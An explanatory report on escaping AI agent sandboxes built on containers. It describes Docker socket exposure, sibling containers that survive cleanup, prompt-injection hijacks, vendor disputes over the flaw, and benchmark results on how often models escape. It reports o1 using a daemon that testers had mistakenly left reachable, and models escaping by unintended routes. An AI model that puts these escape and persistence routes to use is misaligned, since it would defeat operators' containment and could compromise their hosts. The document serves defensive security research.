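# Container escape and lasting access from short-lived AI agent sandboxes: host sockets, broad credentials and runtime controls

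## What a container isolates and what it does not

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. People review little of the code an agent runs, so operators usually confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Very often the sandbox is a container, a group of processes that the host's kernel separates from the rest of the machine but still serves directly. The host is the physical or virtual machine that runs the containers, and the kernel is the core of its operating system. An agent's container typically exists for a single task, and the operator's software deletes it afterwards, sometimes within minutes. Deletion ends the container's processes and discards their private files, but any changes they made elsewhere remain.

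An attacker who wants to run code on someone else's server must first find a flaw that allows it, and much of security practice aims to prevent that. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that operators of AI agents grant code execution inside the sandbox by design. Its tests therefore start with an agent that already has a command line inside a Linux container, in most cases as root, the administrator account. The remaining questions are how much the container isolates and how much outside access the operator has given it.

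### Four kernel features

Container software creates a Linux container by combining several kernel features. Each does a different job, and it is easy to confuse which one does what.

Namespaces control what a process can see. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy of it. Because process IDs have a namespace, for example, a program that lists running processes from inside a container gets only the container's own. Other namespaces cover mount points, network devices, host names and user IDs, but the date and the kernel's keyring (a store for secrets) have none. A container allowed to set the date would therefore set it for the whole host, so something other than namespaces has to prevent that.

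Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use, so a job that leaks memory hits its container's limit and the host keeps running. Docker states that control groups play no part in keeping one container from accessing another's data. A memory limit does not stop a container from copying a password.

Capabilities divide root's powers into separate permissions. On traditional Unix, a web server had to run as root just to use a low-numbered network port, whereas now one capability can grant only that access. Docker starts containers with a short list of capabilities and drops the rest, so root inside a container cannot, for instance, load code into the kernel. Even so, Docker names as a primary risk that the default capabilities and mounts may provide incomplete isolation, either alone or in combination with a kernel flaw. Docker can also map root in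 the container to an ordinary user on the host, but this setting is off by default. Without it, root in the container is treated as root when it accesses any host file it can reach.

Programs use system calls to request actions from the kernel, such as opening a file or starting a process. System-call filters block the calls a container should not make, such as the one that could otherwise let it reboot the host. Docker says its default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls and describes it as "moderately protective". Docker deliberately keeps the list short because each additional blocked call could break a legitimate program.

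An operator can also start a privileged container, which has most of this isolation switched off. Operators do this for convenience when a tool inside needs a privilege that containers lack by default.

### One kernel for host and containers

All four features are code in the host's kernel, which every container on the host shares. A flaw in that kernel can therefore defeat all four at once.

Copy Fail, which researchers disclosed on April 29, 2026, is the clearest recent case. When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps a copy in memory, in the page cache, and uses it for later reads. A bug in a cryptographic module let any unprivileged user change four bytes at a time in the cached copy of any readable file, according to *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a note from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports. The kernel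 never wrote the change to disk, so tools that verify files on disk did not detect it. The bug had been in Linux since 2017.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) affected containers because the page cache has no namespace. A change made from one container was visible to the host and to every other container using the same file (Docker, 2026). The attack needed no special capability, only permission to open one kind of socket, which Docker's default profile allowed. The memory limits and reduced root account on such systems did not stop it. At first it was less certain whether the flaw allowed container escape, which means gaining access to the host or to other containers that the isolation was meant to prevent. The published exploit gave a local user root on a machine without containers. Stanescu (2026), writing for the publisher of Ubuntu Linux in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux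 Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, said only that the flaw might help a container escape, and that nobody had yet published a working exploit for one.

Docker's engineers first tried to close the hole by blocking the dangerous socket type in the system-call filter. But an older system call bundles many network requests together in a form the filter cannot inspect, so they blocked that call entirely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. The next version restored the call and moved the rule into AppArmor and SELinux, two access-control systems that act when the kernel creates a socket, whichever call asked for it. Hosts that ran neither system were still exposed through the older call. Docker told its users that the kernel patch was "the real fix".

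One bug proves little about containers in general, but there have been others. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 published Linux kernel vulnerabilities between January and the autumn of 2026, and that the company no longer considers containers a security boundary. The count includes every sort of kernel flaw, and presumably only a small part of them would allow a container escape. Depthfirst also sells security, so it has a commercial interest in that verdict. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reached a similar view well before this run of bugs. Marchand and colleagues cite its guidance that separation by a shared kernel is generally not a strong boundary on its own, and that operators should treat running the container inside a virtual machine as the minimum.

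Virtual machines and microVMs, which are smaller and start faster, each have their own kernel. CERT/CC confirmed that Copy Fail could not be used directly to cross from such a machine to its host. This boundary is stronger than a container's, but not perfect. In October 2026, Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* described a flaw that let a virtual machine read its host's memory by sending malformed network packets.

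### The daemon, its socket and bind mounts

The discussion so far has assumed a container with no openings to the outside. In practice, operators add them because an agent that can't reach anything beyond its container is of little use.

The most consequential gap in a container's isolation is access to the container daemon, the host service that creates and deletes containers on request. Docker's daemon runs as root unless the operator opts out. Other programs reach it through a Unix socket, a special file that programs on one machine use to exchange messages. A socket that connects to a service on the host is called a host socket. Docker used to use a network port instead, but replaced it because a malicious web page could forge requests to the port. Ordinary file permissions control who can connect to the socket. Docker advises that only trusted users should control the daemon, because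 it will attach the host's entire file system to a new container for any caller it accepts.

A bind mount is a host file or directory that the operator makes visible inside a container. Developers use bind mounts often, and they are nearly indispensable for coding agents, whose edits to the source code are usually meant to outlive the container. Docker's *Bind mounts* explains that a container can write to a mounted directory by default, so a process inside can create, change or delete important system files on the host if the mount includes them. The operator can choose to make the mount read-only. Because a Unix socket is a file, a bind mount can also bring the daemon's socket into a container.

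### Where harmful actions come from

Someone at a company chooses the code that runs in its own web server's container, but the model's output determines what runs in an agent's container, and that can go wrong in three ways.

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is to work on, such as a web page or a bug report, as text in the same input. It may therefore follow instructions that someone has placed in the material, an attack called prompt injection. In 2025 a team at IBM Research attacked two commercial agent products with their makers' knowledge. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that repaired bugs reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone who could open a report could put instructions in it and hide them in the formatting, so that the page showed only blank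 space where they were. When the repository's owner tagged an innocent-looking report for the assistant, the assistant read the raw text and ran the attacker's commands. The developers had restricted it to an approved list of commands, but some of those could launch other commands.

Training models to resist prompt injection does not reliably help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times over* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack. Zorz noted that a larger collection of attacks may contain one attack repeated many times.

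A malicious dependency needs nothing from the model except a decision to install something, because software packages can run their own code during installation or when a program first loads them. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, which are programs that supply tools to agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 16% of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious ran code at installation or loading, while 22% carried prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions. These percentages cover only flagged servers, so they show the mix of methods but not how common malicious servers are.

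The remaining source is the agent itself, which can exceed its task with no outsider involved. While building their tests, Marchand and colleagues found that models had escaped the container by four routes the testers never intended, two of which relied on default login credentials left on the surrounding virtual machine. The models had been told to escape, so they were not disobeying. But their behavior shows that a capable agent pursuing a goal will try whatever it finds, and an agent with an ordinary task may do the same with a credential that nobody meant it to use.

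The container's defences work the same way in all three cases, because the kernel checks what a process is permitted to do, and a hijacked agent has the same permissions as one working as intended.

### Broken isolation and granted authority

When an agent's container does harm outside itself, people tend to say that the agent "escaped". The word covers two quite different failures.

In the first kind of failure, broken isolation, code gets past a separation that the kernel was supposed to enforce. This requires a flaw in the kernel or the container software, such as Copy Fail. In the second, granted authority, code uses access that the operator gave it, such as a writable directory, a host socket or a cloud credential. No flaw is needed, and the kernel still enforces all its rules. If the harm would have happened even with no bugs in the kernel or the container software, the failure was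 usually one of granted authority.

When the IBM team took control of the GitHub assistant's container, Eykholt and colleagues found that it could still reach internal resources without a kernel attack. These included cloud storage with copies of repositories that other customers had registered. The existing monitoring raised no alarm because the requests came from a trusted internal service. The team describes agents in this position as "controllable insiders". Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of Ox Security made the same point to Infosecurity Magazine: "The agent already has the permissions it needs."

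The fault was that the agent had been given much more access than the job required. The assistant's developers argued, roughly, that an agent using the authority it was given is not a failure, because a user who tags a report for the agent consents to everything it then does. But the owner who applied the tag consented only to a bug fix, could not see the hidden instructions, and had no say over what storage the container could reach.

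The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. Marchand and colleagues count both kinds of failure as sandbox escapes, since either can end with the agent reading the host's files, but they recommend careful configuration for exposed daemons and excessive capabilities, and prompt patching for known flaws. The distinction also affects whether stronger isolation helps. Moving an agent from a container into a microVM would have contained Copy Fail, but it does not limit what the agent can do with a cloud credential that the operator places inside the microVM.

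Some attacks depend on both a kernel flaw and the privileges an operator has granted. In October 2026, Cybernews reported a kernel bug that could be exploited only by processes with the capability to administer the network, which many privileged containers have. Either a patch or a narrower grant would have stopped the attack.

### Lasting access

Lasting access is any access or change that survives deletion of the sandbox that produced it. Suppose an operator gives an agent a five-minute job and bind-mounts a developer's whole home directory into the container, though the job needs only the project folder. The home directory contains a list of public login keys, and the host admits anyone who holds a private key matching one on the list. During the job, a malicious package adds a key. Deleting the container removes the package but not the new key, because the list is a file on the host.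 The key's owner can still log in a month later.

Every step of that relies on granted authority. Broken isolation can also give an attacker lasting access, but it doesn't always. A change made through Copy Fail exists only in memory and disappears when the kernel discards the cached copy, so by itself it outlives the container but not a restart of the host. An attacker who used it to become root on the host could add the login key, which would survive both the restart and the kernel patch.

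What outlasts a container can also be data rather than a way back in. The second product that Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested was a platform on which customers built their own agents. They found that data persisted in storage from one container to the next, so one user could come across files from another user's earlier session.

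## How a mounted container socket gives control of the host

In the five-minute job example, the malicious package could add its login key only because the operator had mounted the developer's whole home directory. Choosing directories carefully does not protect the host if the operator also mounts the container daemon's socket, because any program that can use the socket can have the daemon mount any host directory, which in practice gives the sandbox root access to the host.

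### What the daemon does with a request

People usually control the daemon through Docker's command-line client, which turns each command into an HTTP request, the kind a browser sends to a web server, and passes it through the socket. iximiuz Labs, a teaching site for container technology, likens the daemon's interface to a typical web interface. Any program that can open the socket and compose a request can use it, so an agent can control the daemon even from a sandbox where Docker isn't installed.

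When a program in the sandbox connects to the socket, the kernel makes the only check, comparing the program's user and group with the socket file's permissions. On Linux, these normally allow access to root and members of the docker group, so a program running as root in the sandbox passes under Docker's default settings.

The daemon then acts on the request without checking who sent it. It receives a caller's name only when the caller connects over the network with a TLS certificate, which proves the caller's identity. Even then, it gives every named caller the same rights by default. Docker's *Access authorization plugin* describes this model as "all or nothing", meaning that anyone who can reach the daemon can run any command. An administrator can add a plugin that approves or refuses individual requests, but must first write or obtain one.

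A program in a container can use the mounted socket to ask the Docker daemon for a new container with the host's whole file system mounted inside. The new container can then change the host's list of login keys, scheduled jobs and system programs, since all of them are files. The program that made the request never leaves its own container, and every component works as documented. This is why Docker warns that only trusted users should control the daemon.

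Docker also warns anyone who creates containers from a web server to check the parameters more carefully than usual, because a malicious user could otherwise make the daemon create arbitrary containers. Agent platforms usually have a similar service that creates a sandbox for each task. If that service passes the daemon a directory name supplied by the agent or its user, the agent can direct the daemon without access to the socket.

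Operators can also open the interface to the network, but the current daemon will not start if they do so without TLS. Docker notes that a firewall that blocks other machines from the port may still leave it open to containers on the same host.

### Siblings of the sandbox

When a container requests a new container through the mounted socket, the daemon creates the new one alongside it, not inside it. Mouat (2015), in *Running Docker in Jenkins (in Docker)*, called such containers "siblings" and contrasted them with Docker-in-Docker, where a complete second copy of Docker runs inside a container. The daemon resolves every path it receives against the host's filesystem, not that of the container that sent the request. This affects Testcontainers, a programming library that starts databases and other services for software tests. When the tests themselves run in a container, Testcontainers'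 *Patterns for running tests inside a Docker container* tells developers to mount the source code at the same path that it has on the host.

A sibling container takes its settings from the request that creates it, so it doesn't inherit any limits the operator set on the sandbox's capabilities, memory or network. Docker's reference for creating containers lists options that let the caller give the new container a view of all the host's processes, direct access to a disk, or a different network. The caller can also ask for a privileged container, which in Docker's words "is not a securely sandboxed process" and can take control of the host even while the sandbox's own restrictions remain in force.

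The sibling can also outlive the sandbox, running in the background until its main process ends. By default Docker doesn't start it again after that, but the caller can attach a restart policy. Under the strictest policy described in Docker's *Start containers automatically*, the daemon restarts the container whenever it stops, and also after the daemon itself restarts. Debian and Ubuntu start Docker at boot by default, so on those systems the sibling would start again after the host reboots. The policy takes effect once the container has been up for ten seconds, so a job of several minutes leaves enough time. The sibling appears in the daemon's list of containers, but software that deletes only the container it created will leave it running.

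Deleting the sibling as well does not undo its changes to a mounted host directory. The interface also manages images, the templates from which Docker creates containers. By default, when someone starts a container, Docker fetches the image only if the host has no copy, and otherwise uses the stored one. A caller who replaced the stored copy could therefore alter sandboxes that the operator later creates from it, and a cleanup that checked only running containers and system files would miss the change. Docker's *Advanced configuration options* describes a wider attack, in which a malicious container uses the daemon to build tampered images and push them elsewhere, spreading the damage to machines that never ran the agent.

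A caller can also use the interface to run commands in existing containers and copy files out of them. On a host that runs agents for several customers, one mounted socket therefore exposes every customer's sandbox, along with any passwords the operator supplied to the other containers as settings.

### Read-only mounts and the docker group

Mounting the socket read-only does not make it safe, though operators often believe it does. The setting stops a process in the container from deleting or renaming the socket file or changing its permissions, but the process can still connect to the socket. Sending a message through a socket does not change the file system, because the kernel passes the message to the daemon without storing it in the file. The process can therefore still send the daemon a request to create a privileged container. The same is true of other host sockets, such as an SSH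 agent's, through which a process can use a developer's login keys.

The monitoring company Datadog provides customers with an automated check, *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them*. It fails a container even if the mount is read-only, because the mount "still allows every call of the API". It also fails any container that mounts a directory containing the socket. This is sensible because an operator who mounts the host's directory of running services for another purpose may not realise that it includes the daemon's socket.

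Running the sandbox as an ordinary user helps only if the socket's permissions deny that user access. Often they do, which breaks the agent's tools, and someone fixes this by adding the user to the host's docker group. Docker warns that this group "grants root-level privileges to the user". Members can send the daemon the same requests that root can, so running as an ordinary user then adds almost no protection.

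Membership in the group that can use the Docker socket matters even when an agent runs directly on a developer's machine, outside any container. Permanent membership gives every process in the developer's login session access to the socket, including an agent started from that session. To reduce this exposure, Docker describes a setup in which the developer stays out of the group and types a password to open a single command-line session with access. But Docker says the password is not a boundary against malicious code running as the same user. Such code can alter the developer's scripts and configuration, then wait until the developer uses them in the session that has access.

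### Why teams mount it anyway

*Sneaking Around Docker and Kubernetes Isolation* in Linux Magazine describes an exposed Docker socket as a common insecure configuration in build pipelines, the automated systems that compile, test and release software. A pipeline that runs in a container often has to build container images. Mouat wrote in 2015 that mounting the socket was simpler to configure than Docker-in-Docker and let the pipeline reuse images and partial results already on the host. Coding agents have the same needs, since a developer who asks an agent to fix a service will usually want it to build the service and run its tests against a real database.

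Monitoring software is a different case because it needs information about all the containers on a host, which the daemon has. Datadog's monitoring software connects to the socket by design, and the company's check exempts the software's official images. Datadog has an obvious interest in this exemption, but there is an argument for it because the program is fixed, it comes from a known supplier, and the customer installed it to watch the host. However, the program only needs to read, and the plain socket offers no way to limit it to reading.

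A container with the socket can have the daemon start a privileged container at any time, which is the reason Datadog gives for its check. Some advice still presents the mount as the safer choice. According to Baeldung, a site of programming tutorials, mounting the socket speeds up builds and avoids the security risks of privileged containers. It does speed up builds, and the pipeline's own container does not need to be privileged, as it usually does with Docker-in-Docker. But the risk moves to a container that the operator did not configure.

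The Eclipse Foundation hosts open-source projects and runs a shared build service for them. When asked on a mailing list whether a build could start its own containers, Barbero answered in *Starting sibling containers* that it could not, because letting people mount the socket "basically grants root access to the host". Allowing this would have given root access to everyone who could submit a build.

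### The sockets of other runtimes

Docker is one of several container runtimes, the programs that create and run containers on a host. The common alternatives also offer sockets, and what a caller gains through one depends on the account its service runs under.

containerd and CRI-O are the usual runtimes under Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine, or node, has a runtime with its own socket, which the local Kubernetes service uses. Kubernetes warns that an attacker with access to this socket can launch new containers or interact with running ones. People who use a cluster properly send their requests to a central API server, which can refuse a dangerous container and keeps an audit log. Kubernetes lists the runtime's socket among the ways around that server, so a cluster's rule against privileged containers does not help here.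 How far the attacker gets beyond the node depends on which secrets its containers hold. Kubernetes advises operators to forbid mounts that include the socket, whether directly or through a parent directory, and to restrict the socket to root where possible.

Docker also relies on containerd to manage its containers, so even outside Kubernetes, a Docker host commonly has a second socket from which a process with root's permissions can start containers. If an operator removes Docker's socket from the sandbox but mounts the directory that holds containerd's socket, a process in the sandbox with those permissions can still start containers on the host.

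Podman, an alternative to Docker, has no daemon that runs all the time. The operating system starts its service when a client connects to the socket, and by default the service stops after five seconds without activity. The timeout saves resources but offers no protection, because the next connection starts the service again. According to Podman's manual, the API "allows arbitrary code execution as the user running the API", and there is no way to limit or audit the access. For the system-wide socket, that user is root. Each ordinary user can also have a rootless socket, which is safer because a caller cannot rewrite the system's own files through it.

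Even so, the rootless socket gives full access to the developer's home directory, which normally holds much of what an attacker wants, including source code, browser data, login keys and saved cloud credentials. The attacker could also add a login key there without root, as in the earlier example. On systems with SELinux, Podman's instructions for using the socket inside a container include turning off the labels that SELinux uses to separate containers from host files.

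Docker Desktop, the version of Docker that most people use on Mac and Windows, runs the daemon inside a virtual machine. A container that mounts the socket there gets control of that daemon and root in the virtual machine. This protects the computer's operating system from damage, but not its files, because Docker Desktop shares many of them with the virtual machine. On a Mac, it shares the directory that holds all users' home directories by default. According to Docker's *Platform FAQs*, the program that shares the files runs as the desktop user, so containers can reach only what that user could open. The resulting access is close to what a rootless socket gives.

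On Windows the limit appears to be weaker. A contributor to the Docker forum thread *Seeking clarity on Docker Desktop for Linux and it's virtual machine(s)* notes that one of the two Windows set-ups, based on Microsoft's Linux subsystem, makes all files available without explicit sharing. A flaw disclosed in August 2025 let any Linux container on Docker Desktop reach the daemon over an internal network address, with no socket mounted, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. On Windows, the cloud security company Wiz reports, an attacker could then mount the host's file system as administrator. The flaw gave containers much the same access as a mounted socket does. Docker has fixed it, and Wiz lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

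Docker considers socket mounts dangerous enough that Enhanced Container Isolation, an optional mode of Docker Desktop, blocks them by default. Administrators can make exceptions for images they trust. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-6406* describes a convenience option that bypassed this block and could also give the container the user's logins for image registries.

### Trusted code and short lifetimes

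People who know these risks and still mount the socket often do so because they run only trusted code in the container. A user in the forum thread *Docker-in-docker vs mounting /var/run/docker.sock* had run scripts on hosts for years and saw no great harm in the socket, as long as they took the same care as with any other root-level scripting. That is reasonable for a script that an administrator wrote and read through beforehand, because the administrator already has root and the socket is just another way to use it.

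Nobody can review an agent's commands in advance, because the model generates them as it runs, and prompt injection or a malicious package can add an attacker's code. Docker Desktop's exceptions for trusted images have the same problem. An administrator may inspect an image and find only harmless tools such as a shell and a compiler, but cannot tell from this what the model will do with them. Trusting an image works better for a monitoring program with fixed behaviour, although the operator is then trusting every future update with root on the host.

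The second defence is that the container lives only for minutes. This ends an attacker's live session in the sandbox and leaves less time to search for a kernel flaw. But an attacker with access to the socket doesn't need a kernel flaw, and one request is enough to start a sibling container that has no deadline. If the operator deletes the sandbox a second later, the sibling still runs, because it is managed by the daemon, which runs for as long as the host does.

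The argument is much stronger if the host is equally short-lived. If an operator creates a virtual machine for one task, runs the daemon in it and destroys the machine afterwards, the sibling containers, altered files and tampered images on its disk are destroyed too. Anything that left the machine before then remains, such as a copied credential or an image pushed to a registry. A developer's laptop or a shared build server, where the socket is most convenient to mount, lacks this protection because it stays in use for years.

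## Agent products that exposed the daemon, and tests of AI models

Makers of agent tools have the same reasons as other developers to expose the Docker socket, and several have shipped products that did so. When researchers and users reported the exposure, some makers treated it as a vulnerability and others as a risk that the user had accepted. This disagreement matters because tests of AI models show that agents find and use a daemon within their reach.

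### Penetration-testing agents

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined twelve open-source agents that do this work autonomously. They ran each agent in its default configuration with any optional protection switched on, and assumed that the operator reset the worker containers after every job, even if the developers had not asked for that. The weaknesses they found therefore come from the agents' designs, not from careless installation.

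These agents generally consist of an orchestrator and a worker. The orchestrator exchanges messages with the language model and holds the logs and service passwords, while the worker runs the commands that the model chooses. Because the worker deals directly with the system under test, whoever controls that system can leave files for it to find. Pasquini and colleagues planted such files, each with a hidden flaw, and tested six current models in reconstructions of ten of the agents. The agent ran the researchers' code in 176 of 180 runs, and in the other four the model declined to begin the penetration test. The agents had inspected the files first and found nothing wrong with them. The researchers advise designers to treat the worker as malicious from the start.

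Two of the twelve agents, DarkMoon and PentAGI, come with the Docker socket mounted. DarkMoon's container also shares the host's network and has a bind mount of the directory that usually holds root's login details for Kubernetes clusters. PentAGI mounts the socket only in the orchestrator's container, presumably because the orchestrator has to start the workers. This exposure is narrower, since code in the worker must take control of the orchestrator before it can use the socket. But the researchers did this in several of the products, whose orchestrators loaded files that the worker could change or accepted network requests without a password. They think mounting the socket in PentAGI removes the sandbox's separation from the host by design, and they say the same of CAI, another of the agents, which mounts it in its development configuration.

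Penetration testing needs unusual privileges because many of its tools work with raw network packets or the memory of other programs. The products grant their containers extra capabilities for this work, which does not require the socket.

Pasquini and colleagues gained some form of access to the host in ten of the twelve products. That figure includes three products with no sandbox and covers several kinds of weakness, so it is not a count of hosts exposed through a socket. In ten products, they could also make their access return after the operator reset the worker. RedAmon, for example, keeps part of the worker's program code in a host directory that the worker can write to. Code planted there remains after the container is removed, and the next worker loads it on startup.

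### ai-jail's default

ai-jail is an open-source program that confines coding agents on a developer's own machine, mainly by hiding files from them and limiting where they can write. Until July 2026 it also mounted the Docker socket into the sandbox, with write access, on every machine that had one at the usual path. The maintainer, akitaonrails (2026), in *AI-Jail*, explains that coding agents often need to start a test database and that the automatic mount saved users some configuration. The project's documentation disclosed the mount and described it as a choice in favour of usability.

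On July 25 a user reported that an agent in the sandbox could read any file on the host as root. The maintainer confirmed the report and released a fix, version 1.16.0, the same day. ai-jail's other protections had worked as designed, but they applied only to the agent's own processes, not to the daemon that fetched the files.

Since version 1.16.0, ai-jail has kept the socket out of the sandbox unless the user asks for it. If they do, it warns at launch that this amounts to giving the agent root on the host. The program's strictest mode had never included the socket. The maintainer still enables the socket for a few projects, where the risk is unchanged.

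The maintainer knew the mount was dangerous and warned about it in the documentation, but now calls the old default "a design mistake". The argument is that a default can be dangerous enough to be a vulnerability in itself, even if the danger is documented. This is fair, since someone who installs a sandbox wants protection and will not usually search its documentation for cases where it provides none.

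### Coding agents and Docker Desktop

A sandbox can leave the daemon exposed even if its maker never mounts a socket. On a Mac, the AI code editor Cursor and the coding agents Codex (from OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (from Google) can run an agent's commands without a container. The commands then run as ordinary processes under Seatbelt, a macOS feature that limits what a process may do. All three products' Seatbelt rules deny everything except what the agent needs, which is safer than permitting everything and listing exceptions.

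*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, July 2026) reported that an agent in any of these sandboxes could still read and change the developer's whole home directory if Docker Desktop was running. The sandboxes confined writing to the project folder and temporary folders, but they let the agent run other programs, read most files and, once the user had allowed it, use the network. macOS counts a connection to a Unix socket as network use, so an agent with network access could send requests to Docker's daemon, which Seatbelt did not restrict. The daemon could reach the home directories that Docker Desktop shares with it.

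The exposed files included login keys, saved credentials and browser data. To show that access could outlast the agent's session, Lisichkin had the agent alter a settings file so that a harmless program opened whenever the developer started a terminal. Lisichkin gave the agent its instructions directly, but notes that prompt injection through a project's documentation would also work.

This was a case of granted authority, since no part of the operating system failed, but nobody had decided to grant it. The developer had installed Docker Desktop for other work, and the makers of the agents had written rules for each agent's process without accounting for what another program would do at the agent's request.

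Lisichkin's employer, Pillar Security, sells software that monitors this kind of interaction on developers' machines, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. The report was one of a series in which the company described escapes from four coding agents. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) write in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that in almost every case the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or acted on its contents, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox directly. Editors and version-control tools routinely treat files in a project as instructions for building, testing or checking it. These files also outlast the agent's session, since the developer wants to keep the project.

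### Three answers to the same report

Lisichkin sent the finding to all three makers. Cursor accepted it as a high-severity vulnerability, agreed that the daemon's socket belonged outside the sandbox, and fixed the problem under the advisory GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, appears to describe the same flaw and gives it a severity of 7.7 out of 10. The entry covers Cursor for macOS before version 3.0.0 on machines that had both Docker Desktop and a tool for building development containers. On those machines, the agent could run commands as the user without asking for further permission.

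OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid Lisichkin for the report, but it classed the finding as informational and declined to issue a vulnerability number. Its reasons were that the problem depended on the user's configuration and did not affect every session, and that a proxy in Codex's current permissions system blocks access to any Unix socket the user has not allowed.

The second reason holds for only some users. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, still in beta, in which a user must list a socket such as Docker's before the agent can use it. According to the same page, Codex ignores these profiles if the user starts it with the older sandbox option, as Lisichkin did. Even with a profile, turning on network access does not start the proxy by itself, so an operator who relies on the socket rule should check that the proxy is running.

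The first reason is stronger, but it also applied to Cursor, whose sandboxed automatic mode was on by default but required the user to enable network access. The two companies rated much the same exposure very differently. OpenAI's point concerns how many people are at risk, but it does little for those who are. A developer may turn on network access just to let the agent download packages, with no indication that this also makes the home directory writable.

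The Gemini CLI team replied that this was not a bug because the documentation already described the risks. The team probably meant Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, which says that the default macOS profile allows broad file reading and network access, and warns that sandboxing does not remove every risk. But the page also says that the profile limits writes to the project directory. Lisichkin's demonstration wrote outside that directory, which would have surprised even a careful reader. ai-jail's documentation had been more explicit about its own socket, but its maintainer decided that documenting it was not enough.

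The page also tells users to mount the host's Docker socket if they run Gemini CLI inside a container and want to use its sandbox. The CLI then starts the sandbox as a sibling container. As in PentAGI, the socket is mounted in the container that starts the sandbox, and an agent confined to the sandbox does not necessarily have access to it. The instructions do not warn users about the access the mount gives to anything that takes control of the outer container.

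Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was not among the products in the report, but its documentation covers the same risk. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, allowing the Docker socket through the sandbox "would effectively grant access to the host system". The page describes Docker's command-line client as incompatible with the sandbox and suggests that users exclude it, so that Docker commands run outside. This leaves the decision to the user, who normally has to approve each such command. Yet the page also gives "approval fatigue", the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them, as a reason for having a sandbox.

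### Measuring whether models can escape

In all of these product cases, a person found the exposure and then directed an agent or planted something for it to find. Marchand and colleagues recount an earlier case, from a 2024 hacking exercise, in which OpenAI's o1 itself found a Docker daemon that the testers had mistakenly left reachable, and used it to read protected files.

Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench to test whether AI models can escape containers. In each of its 18 tasks, a container with a deliberate weakness runs inside a virtual machine, which serves as the host. The testers put a file on the virtual machine, outside the container, and a run succeeds only if the model submits the exact text in that file. A model that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

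The tasks cover three layers of container software. Four concern orchestration, the management of containers by systems such as Kubernetes. Eight concern the software that creates and runs containers, including its settings, and six concern the kernel. The testers ran each of nine models five times on every task, for 90 runs per model, and stopped a run once it used 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need to complete it. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and their ratings rarely differed from the first expert's by more than a point.

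| Difficulty | Tasks | Expert's estimated time | Success in the first tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | under 10 minutes | high for the large models |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | high for the large models |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | none for any model |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | none for any model |

An exposed Docker socket is one of the three easiest tasks, along with a privileged container and a writable mount of the host's configuration directory. All three are mistakes that operators make for convenience. The harder tasks mostly require the model to exploit a known flaw in the kernel or the container software. Small models handled the simplest tasks but did badly on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its runs overall, and GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, in 16%.

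Marchand and colleagues give two overall success rates for Opus 4.5, 49% and 56%. The 49% is the share of its runs that succeeded, 44 of 90. It succeeded in 14 of its 35 runs at level 3 (40%) and in none above that level, so it must have succeeded in virtually all of its 30 runs at levels 1 and 2. The paper also describes the 56% as a share of runs, which cannot be right if the 49% is correct. The 56% is probably the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, because the paper compares it with that measure for a later model, and 10 of the 18 tasks is 56%.

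Some differences between models reflect willingness more than skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its runs, against 50% for the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened its skills. Their transcript review also points to reluctance. In 92% of the failures they examined, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its tokens, and it often wrote that it could not continue without proof of authorisation. Operators cannot rely on this reluctance, because models that objected at one point in a run often went on to finish the task.

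The testers also ran GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with a hint that named the weakness. In runs shorter than 100,000 tokens, both models did much better with the hint, which suggests that much of the early work is finding the weakness. With more tokens, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but helped GPT-5 little. In a real attack, someone who knows that a popular product mounts the socket could put the hint in a web page that the agent will read.

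### Token budgets and cost

A model's success depended heavily on how much text it could produce before the testers stopped it. Marchand and colleagues calculated what share of runs would have succeeded if they had stopped every run earlier, at various token budgets. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. They conclude that a sandbox's safety depends on the budget and number of attempts the operator allows, as well as on the model.

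This trend describes the tasks as a whole, but individual weaknesses differed. In one task, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, as if the model had to do a certain amount of work first. In another, they used anywhere from a few tokens to a great many, which suggests that luck played a larger part and that several short attempts might work as well as one long one. A token limit therefore makes an escape less likely but does not rule it out, and a weakness that no model exploited in a short test may still be exploited in a longer one.

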